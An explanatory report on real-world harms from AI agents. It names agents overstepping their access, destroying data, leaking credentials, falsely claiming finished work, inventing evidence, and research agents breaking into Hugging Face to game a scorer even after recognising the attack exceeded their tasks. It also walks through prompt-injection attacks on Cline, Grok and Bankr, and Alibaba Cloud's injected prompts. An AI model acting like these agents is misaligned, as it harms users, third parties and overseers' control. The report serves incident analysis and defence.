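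In a different case from November 2026, the agent's own actions exposed the secrets. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's settings instead and leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files.

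### Bills that arrive later

An agent that can rent cloud servers can waste money without breaking anything. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from a September report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In a smaller case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up infrastructure on Microsoft's cloud for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a database for large companies at $375 a month and duplicated services that already existed. Everything seemed to work, so the developer didn't discover the mistake until six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

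That developer complained in a public bug report. The case is known because Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched thousands of such reports for *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, which is the best available evidence on failures too small to make the news.

### What users of coding agents complain about

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) from the public pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which ones might describe a safety failure, which left 789. The first author and two annotators then read these and kept 547, discarding setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational consequences.

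To label them, the first author drew up a list of failure types from earlier research and 118 of the issues. The two annotators practised on 100 issues together and then labelled 30 and 39 independently. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The three then labelled the remaining issues independently and settled disagreements by discussion. An issue could have several labels, so the counts below overlap.

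| Type of failure | Issues (of 547) | One reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | Told only to add code, the agent changed a configuration file, and the system would not start |
| Destroying code or data | 134 | The agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session |
| Getting round access controls | 100 | The agent left its permitted folder and edited files in another repository |
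| Losing track of the context | 89 | The agent relied on notes that were eight days old and tried to replace working code |
| Claiming work it had not done | 86 | The agent reported that it had undone a change when it had not |
| Inventing evidence | 53 | The agent made up a history of code changes to explain a crash |
| Exposing secrets | 44 | The agent took credentials from a local file and put them in a request that an outside service logged |

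The annotators graded severity on a five-point scale. They rated 150 issues critical (immediate and irreversible harm) and 176 high (severe damage that would take a lot of work to repair). These 326 issues are 60% of the total. The annotators also recorded the consequences, which again overlap. Systems stopped working properly in 411 cases, users lost data in 170, security was breached in 101 and money was lost in 48. A breach can happen without an attacker. In the study's example, an agent debugging a failed login searched the developer's machine for credentials and sent them to an outside service.

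Bug fixing and setup work account for more than 65% of the issues. About two thirds of the failures in each were high or critical in severity, compared with less than half in documentation and optimisation. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that agents do more damage when they can change things, which is plausible. As they acknowledge, their data cannot show how often each kind of task goes wrong, because nobody files an issue when an agent fixes a bug successfully. For the same reason, 547 out of 16,586 is not a failure rate for coding agents.

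Al Hasan and Biswas set out to study unintended harm during ordinary use, so their selection would exclude cases with attackers. Their study is evidence that accidents are common and often serious, but it can't show that accidents outnumber prompt injections.

### How far to trust a complaint

The annotators confirmed that each issue described a safety failure, but not that the failure happened as described. Their high agreement shows only that they read the issues the same way. Users wrote the issues, often left out the instruction they had given, and rarely attached a full record of the session. This is a particular problem for the most common label, breaking an explicit instruction, because a reader cannot check what the user told the agent.

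Some of the 547 cases also involved no loss. In the example with the outdated notes, the agent planned to replace a working login system, and the user called it a near-disaster in the issue's title. The study uses this case to illustrate lost functionality, but under the AI Incident Database's definitions it would be a near harm at most.

Two complaints about Railway's own assistant, which is not the agent that deleted the PocketOS data, show how a user can be mistaken about the cause of a problem. Both were posted on Railway's support forum. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026), a customer reported that the assistant had swapped a full storage volume for an empty one. Railway's staff replied after several days that the 433 megabytes of data were still there and that an outage had corrupted the database's log. The customer's site was still down, but the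 assistant had apparently not caused the problem.

The other complaint, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), included screenshots of the conversation. Railway's support bot answered that the screenshots showed both changes as discarded, so the assistant had never applied them and the data should still exist. The customer did not reply, and the forum closed the thread automatically. This case is less certain than the first, because a bot interpreted the screenshots and Railway has an interest in clearing its own product. Someone collecting complaints by title would have counted both complaints as deletions by an agent.

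People are also more likely to report a lost project than a small annoyance, so the sample's high share of severe cases is weak evidence of how serious the typical mistake is. Public issues leave out most of what companies handle internally. Many of the 547 concern Claude Code because it has many users and a busy issue page, which is no reason to think it less safe than its competitors. Al Hasan and Biswas also cannot reliably separate the model's mistakes from faults in the program around it. They tried with 15 issues and attributed nine to the model and six to the program.

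### Cases that never reach the news

Most accidents seem to stay out of the news. Wang and colleagues searched for incidents with all kinds of agents up to October 2026 and found 32 harmful ones involving data loss. Al Hasan and Biswas found 170 reports of data loss on the pages of just 13 projects, in a period that ended about nine months earlier. Even if all 32 incidents were among those reports, which is very unlikely, the other 138 would be missing from Wang and colleagues' catalogue. Some of these losses were no doubt small, and some may not have happened as described, but a great many reports would have to be wrong to remove the difference.

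The 170 reports cover only some of the incidents, because an incident is counted only if a user noticed the loss, blamed the agent and wrote about it in public. The manufacturer whose billing records leaked did not know it had anything to report. The developer with the oversized database learned of the mistake from an invoice half a year later, and a larger company might have paid the invoice without questioning it.

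Security vendors have begun to compile longer lists. In a list for Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev count 188 cases without an attacker, compared with 62 harmful ones in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. Cyera sells products that monitor AI agents and restrict their access to data, so it benefits from a high number. Its list is most useful as a set of leads, which someone would have to trace to first-hand accounts and compare with the other catalogues. The PocketOS case shows why this checking matters, since the extent of the loss changed within days.

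### Ordinary tasks and unnoticed hazards

Most of these agents were doing routine work, such as moving a website, checking a billing screen or fixing something in a test environment. Wang and colleagues find the same pattern in the 62 harmful incidents without an attacker, where the agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. A person who knew the company might have recognised the danger, but nothing in the agent's prompt pointed to it. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 141 of their 547 cases to a related weakness, in which the agent treats a password file or login code like any other file.

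The hazard did damage because the agents' credentials allowed more than their tasks required. Grigorev's agent was working on a new website but could also destroy an unrelated course platform. Crane's agent was working in a test environment and found a token that, unknown to Crane, could delete production data. In the screenshot leaks, the agents needed only permission to create a public repository, which an ordinary personal GitHub account includes. No single permission looks reckless when someone grants it, and the owner may not know everything it allows.

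The description by Wang and colleagues fits some cases better than others. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and Lemkin had expressly forbidden changes. Breaking an instruction is also the most common failure in the GitHub study, accounting for 40% of the issues. Part of the difference may come from the sources, because users are more likely to complain when an agent has ignored them. But both explanations can apply to the same event. An agent that has forgotten a rule, or gives it too little weight, may take an action that looks harmless from the prompt but causes serious damage because of a hidden hazard.

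A better-worded rule helps prevent damage only if the model follows it. After the deletion, Grigorev removed the agent's permission to run Terraform commands, and he now reviews every plan himself. Railway changed its interface so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours. These measures work whether the agent has overlooked a hazard, ignored its user or followed an attacker's planted text. They help less with leaks and payments, because delaying a deletion doesn't make a published password secret again or recover money sent to a stranger's wallet.

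## Damage from planted instructions: the confirmed cases and the doubtful ones

Damage from planted instructions is harder to verify than damage from an accident, because it requires evidence that an attacker planted the text, that the agent acted on it, and that this caused a loss. Two public cases have some evidence for all three: an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline in February 2026, and a cryptocurrency transfer that an attacker relayed through the chatbot Grok in May 2026. In the other candidate cases, the agent never acted on the text, a malicious program did the damage itself, or nobody has named a victim.

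### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had passed 5 million installations by early 2026. In December 2025, its developers added a separate agent, built on Claude, to sort bug reports on Cline's GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this agent by filing a report, and that the agent could run shell commands. The title of each report went directly into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could put instructions there.

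The security researcher Adnan Khan found this weakness. His *Clinejection* (2026) describes how an attacker could use a title to reach Cline's release credentials. The sorting agent had no access to those credentials, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the automated job that publishes Cline's nightly test version. A malicious title could get the agent to install a package, whose install script would run without its contents reaching the model. The script could then crowd the genuine files out of the cache and replace them with altered ones. When the nightly job loaded these, it would run the attacker's code and expose the publishing tokens, which also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

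Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times over the following weeks. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. It also replaced its publishing tokens, but for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. He passed the warning on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, somebody used the exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0.

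That version contained one addition, a line that installed the agent OpenClaw on the user's computer. It stayed available for about eight hours. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, which is not a count of victims, since automated systems also download packages. Cline found no malicious code and no access to user data, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. The incident still caused real, though small, harm, because users received a powerful program they had not asked for and the company lost control of its release channel.

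### How the attacker got the token

The official security advisory, republished as OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), attributes the release to a compromised publishing token. An attacker can obtain a token in many ways, so the advisory's summary does not show that prompt injection was involved.

The best evidence that it was comes from Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. He used an AI investigation tool to recover a deleted bug report from a public archive of GitHub activity. Someone had filed it on 28 January from an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation service. The title began with an ordinary complaint about performance, followed by an instruction for the agent to install a package from the attacker's copy of Cline. Five minutes later, the account closed the report and changed its title to "user error".

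Khan had not yet published anything, but he had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's repository. The title closely resembles his tests, and Bargury concludes that the attacker had been watching Khan's activity on GitHub.

We therefore know that someone planted an instruction where the agent would read it. The agent very probably followed it, although nobody has published a log showing this. The agent started automatically whenever someone filed a report, and in Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, the same model followed similar instructions in report titles every time. We are less sure what the attacker's code did next, because Bargury could not recover the script the package was meant to run.

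There are signs that someone tampered with the cache. Several of Cline's publishing jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February, and Khan recognised the pattern from Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had written and released. The dates are consistent with Bargury's timeline, in which the account that planted the instruction was opening and closing test reports until 31 January. Khan considers the bug reports the intruder's most obvious way in, but calls it "unclear" whether the intruder used them.

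The evidence is weakest for the last step, because no published record connects the account that filed the report with the person who released version 2.3.0 three weeks later. Khan writes that the release was "presumably" the work of someone who had exploited the same flaw, while Bargury is highly confident that one person filed the report and released the version. Another intruder could have used the same flaw, or someone could have stolen the token in a conventional way. But a conventional theft would not explain the failed jobs, and it would be quite a coincidence so soon after a stranger had tried this very attack. Injection is the probable cause, but the evidence for it is circumstantial after the first step. AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* is suitably cautious in stating that the actor "reportedly exploited prompt injection", and it lists Cline and its users among those harmed.

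Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The day before targeting Cline, the intruder had used the same account to attack a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for this kind of testing. That attack relied on a conventional flaw and involved no language model. The intruder also chose a harmless package, which suggests the aim was to show that the attack was possible.

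If so, the damage was small because the intruder chose to limit it. Bargury says the attack also exposed the tokens for Cline's editor extension, which has far more users than the command-line version, and that Cline did not replace them until 9 February. For up to twelve days, the intruder may have been able to send malware to a large share of Cline's users. Cline's audit found no unauthorised version of the extension.

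Attackers have tried this on projects other than Cline. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public repositories where agents from several vendors process bug reports and proposed code changes. One attacker hid the instruction in a comment that the model reads but the web page does not display. Another appeared to be testing payloads on a copy of a large documentation project. Microsoft does not connect these attempts with any damage.

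### The transfer relayed through Grok

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by posting on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. On 4 May 2026, Bankr's bot sent 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, from Grok's wallet to a stranger.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) describes the attack in four steps. The attacker first found a Bankr membership token in the wallet that unlocked wider powers to transfer money. Other reports say he sent the token there himself. He then posted a message in Morse code, which Grok translated in a public reply as a plain English payment order addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's controller and made the transfer.

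A public blockchain records the transfer, so it certainly happened. But the attacker deleted the Morse code message and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so its exact wording is known only from other people's posts. The evidence that an injection caused the transfer comes mainly from Bankr. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes the company as saying a "prompt-injection exploit" got Grok to issue the instruction.

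Although Bankr could have had a motive to blame a clever attacker, its explanation is more believable because its developer also admitted an embarrassing mistake. An earlier version of the bot had ignored all replies from Grok to prevent one model from passing malicious instructions to another, but Bankr's developers left this protection out when they rewrote the bot. The company's explanation also fits the public sequence of posts and payment.

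Grok only translated a message, a common request for a chatbot, and could not move money directly. The bot then obeyed a genuine post from the account that controlled the wallet. It treated an outsider's words as the account holder's because Grok had repeated them, and neither program checked where they had come from. CryptoSlate sees the case primarily as a failure of controls, saying that a list of approved recipients or a spending limit could have stopped the payment. It was also a prompt injection, since an outsider with no right to the wallet planted text that got an agent to follow his instructions.

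Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker quickly sold them, but Bankr's developer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned. The unreturned 20% was worth $31,000 to $40,000, based on CryptoSlate's estimate of $155,000 to $200,000 for the full amount. The summary in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives only the full value of the transfer, which overstates the lasting loss.

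Some reports suggested that the attacker kept part of the money as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force rejects this and calls the case theft. According to BeInCrypto, the group claims he offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

The owner of the money is less clear. According to Bankr, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Bankr did not hold the keys either. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists DRB token holders and cryptocurrency wallet owners among the parties allegedly harmed, but names no individual. The case is well documented as a theft by injection, but it lacks an ordinary victim, such as a customer whose agent gave away his savings.

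### The two injections in the ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues do not name the two prompt injections among their harmful incidents, but the Grok transfer is very likely one of them. They rebuilt it as a test case, and it caused a real loss in the period they cover. They have a separate label, "manipulation", for an agent that someone persuades in conversation, but they applied it to only one eligible incident, in payments and trading, and they grouped the Grok transfer with incidents that involve several agents.

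Cline is a reasonable guess for the other. It also happened within the period and involves planted text, an agent's action, and harm to a company and its users. But the paper does not mention it, and the catalogue's labellers could have classed it as a malicious component because the attacker eventually published an altered package. If the guess is right, one of the catalogue's only two harmful injections depends on an inference about what the agent did.

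The Agent Incident Registry also appears to include the Cline case. Its record of an exposed release token matches, though Kumar and colleagues do not name the product. They class the record as a responsible disclosure, so a count of only the registry's attacks "in the wild" would miss what may be one of the best-documented injections.

### Amazon Q, malicious skills and tool servers

In July 2025, an outsider got a change into the public source code of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The change contained a prompt that told an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped it in an official release of the assistant's Visual Studio Code extension, then withdrew the release and published a clean one. Amazon said that the code had failed to run because of a syntax error and had affected no customer resources.

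This case is best described as a failed attack. An attacker planted the text and it reached users' computers, but there is no evidence that any agent acted on it. Amazon is the main source for this and had an interest in reassuring its customers, but victims would probably have come forward, because a sudden loss of files and cloud servers is hard to overlook.

Whether it counts as prompt injection is also debatable. The prompt was hostile text intended for a model, but it arrived inside the product's own code rather than in a web page or email the agent read while working. It got there through a conventional breach of Amazon's process for accepting changes. A user who avoided every suspicious document could still have received it in a routine update.

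The same question comes up with skills and tool servers. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a task, and a tool server connects an agent to an outside service such as a mailbox. Wang and colleagues call a skill or tool server an "untrusted component" if it was malicious from the start or changed after the user approved it. Three of the incidents they rebuilt show how much these cases can differ.

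In one case, the agent sends exactly the email the user wanted, but the mail server's code secretly adds another recipient. This is not prompt injection, because no text has misled the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rebuilt version of the case measures the server more than the model.

In another case, a tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. The agent reads that description as part of its prompt, so an attacker who rewrites it can give the agent new instructions. This works much like indirect prompt injection, although the text comes from a supplier the user chose to trust.

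A malicious skill falls somewhere in between. The user asks the agent to install the skill, and the agent runs a harmful installer because the skill's author made it part of the setup. The agent is following an attacker's instructions, but it is also doing what the user asked.

The Agent Incident Registry includes a research demonstration that affected 16 users who had not consented. It may or may not count as damage from planted instructions, because Kumar and colleagues do not say in their summary how the code arrived.

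The distinction affects which defences work. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions in documents cannot detect a hidden recipient in a server's code. Checking packages before installing them would help with the hidden recipient, but not with a malicious bug report.

Wang and colleagues attribute 82 of ROGUE-AI's 199 eligible incidents (41%) to untrusted instructions. Adding the 21 with untrusted components brings the count to 103 (52%).

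The choice of definition could matter even more for counts of real harm. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the 8 harmful attacks without prompt injection involved malicious components. If all of them did, a broad definition would raise the count of harmful injections from 2 to 10. Different definitions can therefore account for large differences between published counts of injections, but attacks are not the main cause of recorded harm in this catalogue under either definition, because 62 of the 72 harmful incidents (86%) had no attacker.

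### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to its customers' agents

In a case from December 2026, the planted text came from a large company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, many of his queries began to fail. Some of the error responses contained a long block of English text with instructions for the agent to send back information about him and his computer.

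The text contained requests for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the public internet address and the location of his code repository, along with the agent's model, its task and the instructions it was operating under. The developer pointed out that his queries needed none of this.

Before blaming the company, he used a separate program to confirm that the responses came through a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and he found nothing on his computer that could have altered the traffic. The text appeared only when a request carried the exact identifier of the official tool. One other forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompts.

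The company described them as a security measure triggered by the user's high rate of requests. It said it wanted to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and would no longer send such measures as prompts. This doesn't explain everything, because the developer also received the text in reply to a single request. The Hacker News suggests that his earlier heavy use may have left a trace in the system, but there isn't enough evidence to be sure.

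Alibaba Cloud's stated purpose was defensive, but the technique was still prompt injection. The text was written to make an agent disclose its user's data on another party's instructions, without the user's knowledge. It is unclear whether this harmed anyone. The developer sent none of the information, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did. His queries failed, which was a nuisance, but they failed because the company blocked them, not because an agent obeyed the text.

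The lack of a known victim is less reassuring here than in the Amazon Q case. An agent that followed the instructions would have sent a few lines of data without visible damage, so its user might never have noticed. Alibaba Cloud would know whether it received any such data, but it has not said.

### Losses without a named victim

Two more claims, if confirmed, would be among the most serious cases of injection, because both involve agents paying criminals or approving payments to them.

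Researchers at the security company Zscaler described two active campaigns that plant hidden instructions for agents in malicious websites. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* says in its summary that the campaigns led to unauthorised payments and financial losses, and in its explanation that the harm is "realized, not just potential". But the entry names no victim, gives no amount or date for any payment, and describes those affected only in general terms, such as "consumers".

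As with the flaw in Perplexity's browser, the monitor's machine-written text may describe what the pages were designed to do as something that had happened. A campaign can also be called active because its pages are online, even if no agent with access to money has ever obeyed them. The entry is reasonable evidence that someone planted payloads, but not that anybody lost money.

The other claim, made in Daily AI Bites' *The Hidden Security Crisis in AI Agents* (2026), is that attackers altered the memory of procurement agents, which handle a company's purchases, so that they would approve orders of up to $500,000 when their real limit was $10,000. The agents reportedly approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed.

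The article attributes this to research that the security company Zenity Labs published in April 2026, but it gives no title or link, and the claim could not be traced further. It does not name the company that lost the money, say when the fraud took place or explain how anyone discovered it. Even at the inflated limit, $5 million would have required at least ten orders, which would normally leave invoices, supplier records and perhaps a police report, but the article cites none of these.

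The same article is much more specific about demonstrations by the researcher Aonan Guan, who attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. It names the products, explains where he put the instructions and gives the size of two of the rewards he received. It gives no comparable detail for its main examples of real damage, which are the procurement story and another about a financial services company whose agent supposedly gave attackers access to accounts.

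The procurement fraud may have happened to a victim who wanted to stay anonymous. It could equally have started as a hypothetical example that people repeated without saying it was hypothetical. Without the original research, it should not count as a documented loss.

### The cases compared

The table lists the cases by the strength of the evidence that planted instructions caused real harm, strongest first. The Grok transfer comes before the Cline release because the company that operated the wallet confirmed the injection, whereas in the Cline case it is an inference that the agent followed the instructions and that the token was stolen.

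| Case | Who planted the text | What the agent did | Who was harmed | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok transfer, May 2026 | An X user | Grok repeated a payment order and Bankr's bot carried it out | Holders of the DRB token, allegedly; about 80% of the funds came back | The attacker deleted the original message |
| Cline release, February 2026 | An unknown person, in the title of a bug report | Probably installed the attacker's package | Cline and the users who received OpenClaw | No log of the agent obeying, and no proof that the same person published the release |
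| Malicious skills and tool servers | The author of the component, if there was any planted text | Installed or used the component | Varies by case | Often the component's code did the damage, not an instruction to the model |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An outsider who changed the product's code | Nothing, according to Amazon | Nobody known | The prompt apparently never ran |
| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Alibaba Cloud | No known agent sent the data | Nobody known | The company has not said whether it received any |
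| Zscaler's two campaigns | Unknown operators of malicious websites | Made payments, according to the OECD's entry | Nobody named | No documented payment |
| Procurement fraud | Unknown attackers | Approved $5 million in false orders, according to one article | Nobody named | No primary source |

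## Agents run by attackers, and agents that reached outside systems on their own

Sometimes an agent breaks into someone else's systems because its user is an attacker who directs it to. In other cases, the agent enters another organisation's systems while trying to finish a task, though nobody wanted it to. Both kinds of case differ from prompt injection because no outsider's text misleads the agent, but they are easy to confuse with it because the victim sees a fast, automated intruder either way.

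### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, in which Claude collected login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data.

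The operators split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate individually. They also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The deception came from Claude's own users in ordinary requests, so a filter that checks web pages and emails for hostile text would not have helped.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts and notified affected organisations, and it published its findings about two months after detection. The report doesn't give a date for the first intrusion, so some victims may have been notified more than ten days after they were breached.

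The report gives little evidence for its conclusions. It names no victims and contains no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that other companies could look for in their own logs. It also does not explain how Anthropic identified the group as Chinese or state-sponsored. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, describes the link more cautiously as a "likely China nexus". The entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it does not independently confirm it.

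Anthropic's estimate that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical operations" is hard to interpret, because the report does not define an operation or show how Anthropic counted them. The agents clearly did most of the labour, but that does not mean they ran the campaign. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In the report's example of an intrusion, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, but those minutes included the decision to attack.

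Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that did not work. A count of intrusions based on its reports would therefore have been too high.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, since it concludes that Claude's abilities make it crucial for cyber defence. But Anthropic also reports that its own safeguards failed for a time, which a company has little reason to invent. It seems reasonable to accept that the campaign happened and did some harm, and to treat the number of victims and the degree of autonomy as one company's estimates.

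There have been other cases of misuse besides this campaign. The malware library Malpedia tags Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse with 37 other group labels, though a label doesn't show whether a group used agents or harmed anyone.

### The breach notified to Spain's regulator

On 14 September 2026, the president of Spain's data protection agency, Francisco Pérez Bes, announced the country's first personal data breach by an AI agent. According to his post, quoted in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026), an agent using a "known language model" scanned generic files and logged in. It then found vulnerabilities in the application that let it open invoices and change personal data.

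When Pérez Bes wrote this, the agency had been notified of the breach but had not yet investigated it in detail, so the sequence of events presumably came from the notification. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, accordingly writes that an agent "allegedly" did these things. Muncaster's account does not identify the affected organisation or the model. It also gives no date for the breach, so the delay before the announcement is unknown.

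The claim that a person was behind the attack is also an inference. Pérez Bes called the agent "an instrument" for linking the phases of the attack, and Muncaster takes this to mean that somebody used it deliberately. That is probably right, but two months earlier another victim had wrongly assumed that a person was behind the attack on it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used a language model to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They identified which credentials the intruder had touched, but not which model had powered it. They assumed the attacker was "bound by no usage policy", and they reported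 the incident to the police.

Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. During an internal cybersecurity test for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, they had got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had not intended them to attack anyone outside that environment.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production "workers", the programs that process datasets for the site's users. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, downloaded four private code repositories and took private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. They also copied some private material into public datasets. The agents used an account belonging to a customer of an unnamed company and broke into software that another organisation was running on the cloud service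 Modal. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it three days after it ended, and OpenAI did so eight days after. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents in its own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

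OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security tool's alert to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

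They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

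Many of the agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks, but continued. This sets the case apart from most accidents with agents, such as the deletion of the PocketOS database, where the agent guessed wrongly about what its command would affect. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong, pointed out one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

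This case is more accurately classed as one without an attacker, although the message board makes it look slightly more like prompt injection. Agents acted on instructions they came across in that shared space. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. But no outsider wrote those instructions, and the sender had the same goal as the recipients.

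METR's investigation had limits that make its findings less conclusive. It focused on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. There were too many long transcripts for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

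Some LessWrong commenters concluded that nobody should call the report independent. They also objected that the investigators could not run the research model that had done most of the damage. Both objections are good reasons not to treat the report as a verdict on OpenAI's conduct, which METR was not asked to judge. They matter less for the basic facts of the break-in, because Hugging Face had already described that weekend's events from its own logs before it knew whose agents were involved.

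The case is also weak evidence about the agents customers use. OpenAI says that the agents in this case ran without the safeguards of its commercial products, and that the main model was a research prototype it never intended to release.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.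 At least one other lab, Anthropic, has disclosed recent incidents in which agents went rogue, as Muncaster mentions.

The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report puts OpenAI's own alert first and describes Hugging Face as confirming the connection. That alert, from OpenAI's monitoring, concerned OpenAI's systems and came three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. On either account, nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face in time to stop it.

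The lawsuit also covers incidents other than the one at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI officials told the state the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. It also alleges that agents broke into government agencies, schools and small businesses.

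These are one party's allegations, and losing control of an agent does not always harm someone. If the numbers are right, though, OpenAI knew of at least 52 incidents that it had not disclosed, almost two thirds of the total. For comparison, Wang and colleagues found 62 harmful incidents that involved no attacker, across all companies and users.

### The Australian health portals

Another OpenAI agent got into health portals run by the Australian government and reached statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government began an investigation in September 2026. Wang and colleagues, who report the case, built an offline version in which the agent's browser had a saved sign-in for the restricted part of a portal. Agents based on five current models used the sign-in to enter that part in 14 of 15 sessions, but did so in none of the 30 control sessions that lacked the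 suspected cause.

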